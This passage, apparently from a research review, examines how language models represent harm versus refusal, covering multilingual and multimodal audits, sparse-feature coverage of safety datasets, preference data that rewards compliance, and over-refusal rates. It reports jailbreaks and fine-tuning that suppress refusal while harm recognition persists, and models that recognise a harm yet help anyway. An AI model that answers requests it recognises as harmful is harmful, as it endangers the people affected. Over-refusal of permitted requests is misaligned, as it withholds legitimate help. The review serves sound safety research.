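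Zhao and colleagues conclude that refusal steering leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but the bomb example makes that hard to know. Refusal steering produces "No" for both the cake and the bomb, presumably because "No" is a word of refusal, so an unchanged "No" about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgment. One of the researchers says in an online reply that steering can also make the model ignore the question and decline to answer. The test does show that the two directions have different effects, which is what the diagnosis requires. The directions also have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

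Later work supports the separation, though less cleanly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal signals in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Steering along the harm direction reversed only 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Among four models tested for what refusal depends on, it depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A weak link between harm and refusal may therefore be normal for some models.

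The harm signal also seems to survive some attacks that defeat refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harm signal either. After a customer fine-tunes a model, it could therefore start answering a category of requests it used to refuse, while still recognising them as harmful.

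### Harm directions that change with the category

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. If an auditor uses a harm direction that fits a category badly, the resulting low scores can look like a failure to recognize the harm.

Other work partly supports this. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, a study of Olmo 3 7B during training, reports that the directions for different subcategories never merged into one, although they shared much of their structure. Shah and colleagues' probes in Llama-3.1-8B were far more similar to one another, perhaps partly because they used the same harmless prompts.

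The claim about refusal is more contested. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update, reports two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two harm categories, but leaves the details for a later paper. Joad and colleagues found fairly similar directions for the four kinds of refusal they took from SORRY-Bench. Refusal directions are probably more consistent than harmfulness directions, but that doesn't mean one refusal direction serves every category.

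### Does the score describe the model or the prompt?

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the two token positions on 15 open models. They used a neat check for whether a score follows a model's own decisions. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The statistic is

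$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

$\Pi$ would be zero if both models gave every prompt the same score, because any match with A's refusals would be cancelled by an equal mismatch with B's. It would be positive if each model's score followed that model's own behaviour. A direct measure of each model's tendency to open with a refusal gave $\Pi$ values of 0.45 to 0.49.

The results confirmed Zhao and colleagues' basic finding that scores from the last instruction token were largely independent of each model's decision, while scores from the last template token followed it. However, the harm score worked poorly on new wording. On reworded and disguised prompts, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' original method in every model. Better activation probes only matched text classifiers.

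A low score on an unusual prompt doesn't establish that the model missed the harm, because the measurement may have failed. A high score on a request that the model answered is better evidence that it recognised the harm and answered anyway, though the request may score high only because it is worded like other harmful ones.

Mishra and colleagues found that the instruction-token score was largely shared across models. The score is useful for the diagnosis because it doesn't depend on any one model's refusals, but a score that is nearly the same in 15 models reflects the prompt more than any one model's training. An auditor needs a score that is independent of the model's refusals and still sensitive to what that particular model has failed to learn, and nobody has yet shown that the instruction-token score is both.

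### The same harm in six languages

Comparing languages gives a cleaner test than comparing harm categories, because researchers can translate a request and keep its meaning roughly constant. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 malicious requests, each with a benign counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

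At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another. The middle layers also carry the least information about which language the user wrote in. A probe identified the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

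The change that accompanies a refusal comes later and is much larger. It is almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. By this stage, the languages also rely on different parts of the network. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 128 subnetworks, or experts. At layer 11, the experts most associated with harm overlap substantially between English and the Indian languages. At the last layer, the overlap falls to about chance level.

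Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages arises in the later steps that turn detection into refusal, not in detecting harm. To test this, they added the harm direction to the activations at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones.

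This is a good example of how internal analysis can locate a gap that comes after the model recognises harm, which counting refusals cannot do. But the conclusion is too strong. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the directions. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, against 22 to 25 for the other languages, and a probe for harm was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. If adding more of the harm signal restores refusal, the original signal may have been too weak. The diagnosis also needs more evidence about behaviour. The compliance rates that Kompella and Mahajan give by language come from their second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which helped with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

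*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a similar pattern in three text models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of online text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction built from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones, but scores there were lower.

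A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 9. In English, harmful requests score 14 and harmless ones score 4. In Swahili, they score 8 and 2. The score separates the two kinds of request perfectly in both languages, but the model answers every harmful request in Swahili. Whether this is a failure of recognition or of refusal depends partly on where the auditor sets the cutoff for counting a request as recognized.

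Without retraining the model, Aziz and colleagues recalibrated the cutoff for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then adjusted the harm signal according to the result. In the six languages with the least text, the model then refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones by 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 points for two existing steering methods. The model still answered some harmful prompts after the researchers strengthened the harm signal, so a weak signal can't be the only problem.

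### When the assistant can see and hear

*Safety for Whom? Benchmarking Understanding Beyond Refusal in Egocentric Multimodal Assistants* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It describes STOU, a benchmark for assistants in devices such as smart glasses. STOU pairs short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful requests, such as how to film someone secretly.

To measure recognition, the researchers ran a separate test in which each model had to name the action the user wanted and any harm it could cause. GPT-4.1 compared the reply with a reference answer and awarded up to five points for the harm: one for the person affected, two for how the harm would happen and two for its consequence. A request counted as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least three points. Withholding the harmful help counted as refusal, even if the model offered a safer alternative.

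The table gives the share of requests with each outcome. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Understood, answered | Not understood, answered | Understood, refused | Not understood, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 24% | 44% | 17% | 16% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 42% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 24% | 63% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 33% | 44% | 14% | 10% |
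| VITA-1.5 | 9% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 13% | 53% | 7% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18% | 37% | 30% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 22% | 35% | 7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 10% | 6% | 73% | 11% |

Each of the seven open models most often answered without understanding the harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, understood the harm in 70.7% of the requests but answered half of those anyway. VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about equally often, but only Qwen understood the harm in most of the requests it refused.

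Understanding also varied by type of harm. The first column of figures below is a simple average over the seven open models.

| Harm type | Understood, open models | Gemini 3 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 26.5% | 56.3% | 68.9% |
| Psychological | 30.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Societal | 33.4% | 65.2% | 78.6% |
| Financial | 39.9% | 79.9% | 92.0% |
| Physical | 41.6% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
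| Privacy | 42.5% | 85.7% | 92.4% |

Models generally answered requests involving privacy and psychological harm more often than average, although they understood privacy harms best and psychological harms poorly. MiniCPM-o 4.5, for example, gave unsafe answers to about 84% of privacy requests and 86% of psychological ones. It understood 55.8% of the privacy requests and refused only about 16%, so it must have understood and still answered at least about 40% of them. It must also have answered at least 39% of the psychological requests without understanding them. Both failures occur in both categories but in different proportions, much as in the invented example.

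### Why the text-only results look different

Han and colleagues tested whether a model can explain a harm, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for a signal in its activations. Explaining a harm is harder, because a model might register that a request is dangerous and still fail to name the victim or the consequence. The share of requests counted as understood also depends on the pass mark. On a sample that people also graded, requiring only one point for the harm would have raised that share from 62.7% to 76.4%, and requiring all five would have lowered it to 53.3%.

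Text-only models can also seem to miss the harm when researchers judge by what the models write. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labelled the written reasoning of four models sentence by sentence. In 70% of the cases where the reasoning turned harmful, no nearby remark raised a safety concern or explained one away. That doesn't prove the models missed the harm. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorts harmful answers by whether they acknowledge the harm, and warns that these labels don't show what the model recognised internally. Asking models directly can instead suggest that they see the harm and answer anyway. In Bugaud's audits, models identified a harm and then helped with it in 4% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the domain.

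The studies' requests differ as much as their measurements. Most text studies use prompts that state the harm plainly. Han and colleagues used a model to write many of their requests and told it to leave the danger partly implicit, so that it would become clear only alongside the video. The model being tested has to work out what the user is referring to before it can recognise any harm, and VITA-1.5 identified the requested action only 33.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models understood more when the same request arrived as text rather than speech, but the difference of 1.4 to 12.3 percentage points is too small to explain the whole result.

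Some of the labels are debatable too. One request in the societal category comes from someone who has taken a shared company car without filling in the log. One in the sexual category asks whether an object is a suitable size to insert into the user's body, which could be an ordinary question about sexual health. A model that treats such requests as harmless may be right, which may partly explain the low scores for sexual harm. Models did worst on requests that could harm the user. Gemini understood 46.8% of those, compared with 84.4% of requests aimed at someone visible in the video. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat risks to oneself as a personal choice.

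Han and colleagues did not measure activations, but reading them from the same models on the same videos would help settle the question. If the harm signal were strong on requests that the models failed to explain, the models would be recognising the harm but failing to describe it. If the signal were weak, they would need better training in combining what they see with what they hear.

### What stays active behind a refusal

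Two models that refuse harmful requests equally well can still differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan et al., 2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 prompts. The other was first trained to give harmful answers to those prompts, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of HarmBench requests on average.

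The researchers then translated each model's intermediate activations into words at four points in its answer, keeping the 20 highest-ranked words or word pieces at each point. A language model judged which words named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. For instance, "phishing" appeared in one model's activations while it refused a phishing request. Words that only identified a danger or suggested a precaution didn't count.

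The table shows how many more harmful words per list the previously exposed model had than its twin, averaged over three training runs.

| Hazard | 0.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.025 | +0.193 | +0.071 |
| Self-directed harm | +0.020 | +0.103 | +0.149 |
| Exploitation | +0.045 | +0.106 | +0.139 |
| Privacy abuse | +0.099 | +0.143 | +0.111 |
| Cyber abuse | +0.101 | +0.183 | −0.066 |
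| Economic wrongdoing | +0.168 | +0.070 | +0.134 |
| Deceptive influence | +0.109 | +0.022 | +0.083 |
| Identity-targeted abuse | +0.055 | +0.029 | −0.093 |

The differences are small. A value of 0.1 means one extra harmful word in every ten lists. Five of the eight hazards show a positive difference at all three sizes, but their ranking changes from one size to the next, so the results don't show which hazard safety training leaves the most behind on.

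The previously exposed models were also easier to make unsafe again. After 200 new harmful training examples, the exposed 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests and its twin to 32.9%. By 800 examples, the two rates were level. The early gap was smaller at 7 billion parameters, with 47.3% against 43.3%. Two models that both refuse every harmful request can therefore still differ in how easily later training would undo those refusals.

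The method has clear limits for finding harms that safety training covers poorly. A model can hardly recognise a phishing request without representing phishing, so finding harmful words in its activations when it refuses doesn't by itself show a fault. Yang and colleagues could interpret those words because each model had a twin with a known history, which an auditor of a released model usually won't have. The method also takes a fair amount of compute, since it reads activations while the model writes its answer, and fitting the translation for 18 small models took about 131 GPU hours.

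## Can sparse features show what the training data left out?

Every internal measurement described so far starts from prompts in the category under test, so somebody has to think of the category first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might remove that requirement. It learns tens of thousands of features from ordinary text without a list of harms, and some of them respond to robbery, forged documents or covert tracking. A developer can run a safety dataset through the SAE and see which harm-related features no example activates. If the training data left out a harm, the features for that harm should be among the inactive ones.

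*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes that a model learns what harmful content is from general text, and that safety training only connects that knowledge to refusing. If so, a harm feature that no safety training example activates would mark content the model can recognize as harmful but hasn't learned to refuse. This check requires the safety training data as well as the model's activations, so it is mainly useful to developers.

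### From a list of features to new training examples

The Qwen team used an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. They began with a seed set $D$ of existing safety examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign prompts, some direct and some disguised. For each feature $f$, they recorded whether anything in the seed set activates it:

$$c_f(D) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one example in } D \text{ activates } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

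Most features have nothing to do with harm, so the next step narrows the list. Each feature comes with a short written explanation, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A judge model reads the explanation and gives a score $s_f$ between 0 and 1 for how relevant the feature is to safety training. Features that reach a threshold $\tau$ become targets, and the missing ones are the targets that the seed set never activates:

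$$T = \{f : s_f \ge \tau\}, \qquad T_{\text{miss}} = \{f \in T : c_f(D) = 0\}$$

A language model then turns each target's explanation into a direct prompt and rewrites that prompt in several disguised forms. It also writes the answer the model should learn, which is a refusal for a harmful prompt and ordinary help for a benign one. Finally, the pipeline runs the new examples through the SAE and keeps only those that activate the intended feature. Feature coverage is the share of the targets in $T$ that the finished dataset activates.

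In an invented example, an SAE has five features, the threshold is 0.5, and the seed set contains three prompts. One asks for a phishing email, another asks about explosives, and the third is a harmless question about ending a computer process.

| Feature | Relevance score | Seed prompts that activate it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.90 | The phishing prompt | Covered |
| Explosives | 0.95 | The explosives prompt | Covered |
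| Covert tracking | 0.85 | None | Missing |
| Forged documents | 0.80 | None | Missing |
| Commas | 0.05 | All three | Not a target |

The seed set activates two of the four target features, so coverage is 50%. The two missing features are covert tracking and forged documents. For covert tracking, the language model writes a request to follow a partner's phone without her knowledge. This activates the feature, so the pipeline keeps the prompt and pairs it with a refusal. For forged documents, the first prompt is about renewing a passport quickly, and the pipeline discards it because it doesn't activate the feature. The second prompt, about obtaining a passport in someone else's name, does activate it, which raises coverage to 100%.

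The measure is coarse, as the Qwen team acknowledge. A single example covers a feature, even if it activates the feature only weakly. If one seed prompt had mentioned tracking in passing, the tracking feature would have counted as covered and the gap would have disappeared from the list. The pipeline doesn't need anyone to think up a taxonomy of harms, but it can't find a harm that the SAE has no feature for, or one whose feature has an explanation that the judge misreads.

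### Higher accuracy from fewer refusals

A small set of examples written to target specific features covered 99.74% of those features. The same number of examples drawn from WildJailbreak, or generated by asking a language model for general safety-related prompts, left substantial gaps. The 99.74% figure is less impressive than it looks because the pipeline discards any example that misses its target. How the model behaves after training on the examples matters more.

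To find out, the Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples. They tested each version on harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

| Safety examples in training | Attack success rate | Benign prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
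| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the feature-driven examples, a model trained on 8,000 safety examples came within a point of one trained on 120,000. The accuracy column averages two things, the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely and the share of benign prompts it answered. For the feature-driven set that gives

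$$\frac{(100 - 24.0) + (100 - 20.5)}{2} = 77.75$$

The accuracy gains over random synthetic data and over 8,000 real examples came entirely from fewer refusals of benign prompts. These refusals were 15.5 points lower than with random synthetic data, while attack success was 4.0 points higher, so accuracy rose by $(15.5 - 4.0)/2 = 5.75$ points. Compared with the results for 8,000 real examples, benign refusals were 14.0 points lower and attack success was 2.0 points higher.

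The small rise in attack success may be chance. Every rate in the results is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test prompts of each kind. With samples of that size, a four-point difference is well within the noise. The drop in benign refusals is too large to dismiss as chance.

Less over-refusal is useful, but if the missing features marked harms that the model hadn't learned to refuse, as the theory behind the method holds, then covering them should have made harmful answers rarer. The Qwen team kept harmful and benign examples in balance, so a larger share of benign examples doesn't explain the result. Perhaps benign prompts about an unusual harmful concept teach a model to tell harmful requests from benign ones in a way that generic benign prompts don't. Or the method may have fixed some rare harms without the test detecting it, since the test prompts come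 from the same collection as the seed set and the results don't separate one harm from another.

Which language model writes the examples seems to matter little. The Qwen team got very similar results when it repeated the procedure with Gemini 3 Flash instead of the GPT models. *Qwen-Scope* describes coverage as a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

### Choosing examples instead of writing them

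Features can also help researchers choose examples from existing data. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them to build Less is Safer, a dataset of only 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts with safe answers, and half are harmless prompts that look dangerous.

The researchers didn't ask a judge which features concern safety. They compared how often each feature $j$ is active on a safety dataset with how often it is active on general instructions. With $p_j$ as the share of prompts that activate the feature, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is a difference in log-odds:

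$$\text{Score}(j) = \ln\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1 - p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \ln\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1 - p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

Log-odds give high scores to rare but distinctive features. A feature active on 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores about 3.0. A feature active on 60% and 50% scores only about 0.4, even though the gap in percentage points is about five times as large. Features for copyright law, biological weapons and pornography scored highest, and a feature for punctuation scored lowest.

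Every feature with a positive score counts equally as a safety feature, so simply comparing the two percentages would have produced the same list. The size of the score is only used to break ties later. The list also includes features that aren't specific to safety, such as one for health statistics and one for academic job titles, since many people in safety datasets claim to be researchers.

The selection step then builds the dataset one prompt at a time. At each step it takes the prompt $x$ that adds the most uncovered safety features per word:

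$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

Without the division by length, long prompts would rank highest just because they touch on more things. A 200-word prompt that adds 40 features would score 0.2, while a 20-word prompt that adds 10 would score 0.5. In the real data, a 17-word question about corporate fraud and legal loopholes ranked eighth, while a 212-word request that kept returning to violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

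One model produced the harmless half of the prompts by rewriting mild ones until a guard model flagged them, and another model checked that they were still harmless. In one case, the checker rejected a question about following an official's private schedule because it amounted to stalking, then accepted a question about the same official's public appearances.

### What the over-refusal half contributes

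Li, Yu and colleagues trained several copies of a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The table averages their results over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a model handles safely with the share of harmless prompts it answers, and is high only when both shares are high.

| Training set | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | F1 |
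|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Random harmful prompts, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.3 |
| Feature-selected harmful prompts, 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |
| Over-refusal examples only, 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% | 77.0 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |

Less is Safer has the best balance, even against a dataset more than a hundred times its size, and it also has the best F1 on a newer Qwen model. But training on the random prompts, which came from the same source as its harmful half, led to fewer unsafe answers. As with the Qwen team's data, the advantage is in over-refusal, because half of the examples in Less is Safer are meant to reduce it and the random set has no such examples.

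The fairest test of the features compares the random harmful prompts with the feature-selected ones, because both sets have 2,400 prompts from the same source and neither includes the over-refusal half. In this comparison, choosing prompts by feature coverage had almost no benefit. The selected set's unsafe answer rate was a fifth of a percentage point lower than the random set's, but its over-refusal rate was about four points higher, so its F1 was lower.

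The method did better in a separate experiment, which used 1,200 prompts from a related source and a learning rate ten times lower. Feature selection led to unsafe answers 8.9% of the time on average, against 13.1% for random selection. However, selecting prompts to make coverage as low as possible gave 13.2%, practically the same as random. If better coverage caused the improvement, deliberately poor coverage should have led to more unsafe answers than random selection. The researchers didn't report over-refusal for this experiment, so the lower rate might also reflect a model that refuses more of everything. They chose these training settings partly because they bring out differences between datasets, which may be why the effect shows up here and not in the main comparison.

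Li, Yu and colleagues had a language model read the explanations of about 129,000 features and mark 11,470 of them as safety-related. Their 1,200 selected prompts cover 91.7% of these safety features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts, so selection clearly did raise coverage. When they used the same list to rebuild the dataset, the effect was, as before, mainly on harmless prompts. Over-refusal of those prompts rose from 27.7% to 39.1%, while unsafe answers to harmful prompts stayed at 4.4%.

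A condition combining 1,200 randomly chosen harmful prompts with the existing over-refusal half would settle how much the features contribute, but the researchers don't report one.

### Coverage as a forecast

A stronger claim for coverage comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*. They define feature activation coverage (FAC) by comparing a training set with an anchor set, a large body of text that represents the task:

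$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{train}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of task-relevant features that appear in the anchor set, and $F_{\text{train}}$ is the set of those that appear in the training set. The missing features are those in $F_{\text{anchor}}$ but not in $F_{\text{train}}$. Like a taxonomy, this definition can still overlook some harms, because the features of a harm that is absent from both the anchor set and the training set never count as missing.

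To fill a gap, the researchers had a language model write a few candidate examples for each missing feature. They picked one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, then showed the pair to the language model as a guide for writing more. This covered more features than asking for examples directly.

One of their tests was toxicity detection, in which a model has to identify harmful user queries. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the toxic queries with few false alarms. The new examples raised the score from 39.0% to 62.6%, while the best competing method reached 58.8%. Across training sets, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with FAC. The researchers also varied coverage directly, which is stronger evidence than the correlation because better-made datasets may happen to cover more features. When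 they covered 30%, 60%, 90% and then all of the missing features, the score rose each time. Writing more examples for the same features helped much less.

That is the best evidence that coverage matters for at least one task, but the task is detecting toxic queries, and a model that gets better at labelling them won't necessarily refuse them. In the previous section's experiments, some models recognised a harm and helped anyway, and better detection training wouldn't obviously fix that. The result is also an overall score, not broken down by type of harm.

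When Li, Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model, features from a Llama model made better targets than the Qwen model's own, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The data from Less is Safer also worked on Qwen, although it was selected using a Llama SAE. This is convenient for building datasets, because one good SAE can serve several models, but it makes auditing a particular model harder. If another model's features identify the gaps at least as well, coverage probably measures how varied the data is and gives little information about what the audited model has failed to learn.

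### When the data covers a harm and teaches the wrong lesson

Coverage measures only whether examples of a harm exist in the data, not what a model would learn from them. A dataset containing dozens of weapons requests with helpful answers could activate every weapons feature and score 100%.

This problem is especially easy to miss in preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training makes answers like the chosen one more likely, but the dataset doesn't record why that answer was chosen. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to work out the reasons before training, using Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the Olmo 3 models.

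Single features are often too narrow for this, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together. They also sorted the preference pairs into topics, using features from both answers without regard to which one won. For pair $i$ and a group of features $R$, they then calculated

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \left( \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active on chosen}] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active on rejected}] \right)$$

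where each bracket counts as 1 if the feature passes a small activity threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a refusal group has four features. If the chosen answer activates one of them and the rejected answer activates three, $u_i = (1 - 3)/4 = -0.5$. The pair teaches the model to refuse less. The last step compares the average inside a topic $B$ with the average everywhere else:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \text{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i)$$

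If refusal features average $-0.4$ on pairs about unsafe requests and $+0.1$ on the rest, then $\Delta = -0.5$, and the dataset discourages refusal on unsafe requests, where a developer would want it. Subtracting the average on the other pairs corrects for patterns across the whole dataset, such as longer chosen answers that activate more features of every kind. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only the effects that had the same direction in both halves.

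Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci contained many preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. They then trained models on it to test whether it would make them comply more often. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after training on the preference data than before. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so the data had weakened refusal generally as well as removing some unnecessary caution.

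The forecasts were accurate for common behaviours. The predicted shifts in feature groups explained about 90% of the variation in the actual shifts between the model's answers before and after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). These prompt groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, so each has a small effect on the model that is hard to predict. Rare harms fall into this range, and they are the harms for which auditors most need accurate forecasts.

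A developer can also use the features to correct what the model learns in training. The most reliable method in these experiments was reward shaping, which adds a multiple of a concept's score to the reward during training or subtracts it. For safeguards, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Narrow problems were hard to fix. The researchers filtered out preference examples that taught the model to write questionable fan fiction, but the model still became more likely to write it. They traced this to a much larger group of similar examples in the previous stage of training. An audit of one dataset can therefore miss the main source of a weakness, and most released models have gone through several stages of training.

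Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, moved the same idea to the reward model, the separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and measured how strongly each SAE feature distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity on chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is an average that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 30 and 10, and a $C$ of 10, scores $20/50 = 0.4$. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rate how relevant the features with the largest scores in either direction were to safety, and kept 32 that it rated as highly relevant.

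They used these features to rank the preference pairs. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs, which contributed least to safety, improved the reward model on a standard safety test. Tampering with a small number of top-ranked pairs seriously damaged safety but hardly affected ordinary chat. Thirty-two features are enough to find mislabelled pairs but too few to map dozens of harm categories.

### Does a missing category matter if refusal spreads?

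A gap in the training data is a problem only if the model can't generalize to the missing harms from what it learned elsewhere. Earlier sections described text models that became safer on harms absent from their training examples. Experiments on models that accept images give a clearer idea of where this generalization stops.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They built a small safety dataset with four main categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. They then removed everything about privacy and fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model, on 500 of the remaining examples. The attack success rate on harmful privacy images still fell to zero.

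Improvement was easy to achieve in that experiment. LLaVA initially answered 72.6% of the questions about harmful images, and the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. A model that has just learned to say "I'm sorry" to one kind of alarming picture may well say it to others. The researchers did mix in 5,000 ordinary examples to limit over-refusal. With a similar mixture, the model answered about 81% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 91%. Without the ordinary examples, it answered only 42%.

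Refusal spread much less well from text to images than from one category of harm to another. After safety training on text alone, LLaVA stopped answering plainly worded harmful text prompts. But when a harmful request came with a harmless image, it still answered 85.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% before the training.

In October 2026, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* found the same split in newer models and showed how uneven the spread can be within one untrained area. The study used just 120 refusals to train Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse requests involving direct harm and social bias. It then tested the model on Asimov-2.0, a set of robot-safety rules that the researchers had turned into harmful requests. A typical request asks the model to mark the object that would injure someone if it fell off a conveyor belt. The training data contained nothing from this set.

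Refusals of requests to mark a target rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. That average conceals a large difference between targets:

| What the request would harm | Refused after training | Number refused |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 97.2% | 35 of 36 |
| The robot | 59.0% | 46 of 78 |
| Property | 64.0% | 32 of 50 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 164 requests. The samples are small, but a gap of more than 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on harm to people seems to have carried over almost completely to new ways of harming people, but only partly to damaging things. Severity could also contribute to the gap, because scratching a table is less serious than injuring a bystander, and some requests to damage things may deserve a milder response.

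The training also made the model more cautious on a separate test of harmless requests that look alarming, where refusals rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. A version trained without any benign examples refused almost every harmful marking request and every harmless one in the bias test. As in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, some of the apparent transfer between harms is a general increase in refusals.

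### The untested link to failing harms

None of these studies shows that a model handles a harm badly when features for that harm are missing. The Qwen team and Li, Yu and colleagues pooled all harms when they measured safety, and Li, Wu and colleagues pooled them in a detection task. Bhalla and colleagues come closest, because they used features to predict a change in safeguards and then observed it. But the harmful lessons they found were present in the data, and they measured the change in refusal overall.

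The transfer results suggest that missing features would raise some false alarms. If Zong and colleagues had checked feature coverage after removing the privacy examples, the privacy features would probably have appeared on the missing list, even though the model still refused every harmful privacy image. A similar warning about property damage would have been justified. The coverage formula can't distinguish the two cases because it gives both kinds of feature a zero.

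Researchers could test this directly by removing one category at a time from a public safety dataset, training a model on the rest, and recording which features go missing and how often the model fails in the removed category. With a dozen or more categories, they could see whether the model fails most on the harms that lose the most features. They could then restore examples for a random half of the missing features and check whether the model improves more on those harms than on the others. Training on the 2,400 examples in Less is Safer took about one GPU-hour, so the training runs would cost very little.

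## How well is stereotyping covered?

A model can refuse to write hate speech and still rely on stereotypes when it answers ordinary questions. Refusal rates don't measure this stereotyping, because the model should answer most of those questions. Refusals can also be a form of unequal treatment, if the model refuses the same request more often when it is about one group than another.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Indian caste system. A model that declines to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee will still pick "Brahmin" when asked which caste fits the description "pure and sacred". The researchers, at Enkrypt AI, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts covering seven tasks. Their stereotype score is the share of prompts, excluding refusals, on which a model makes the stereotypical choice, so 0.5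 means no preference.

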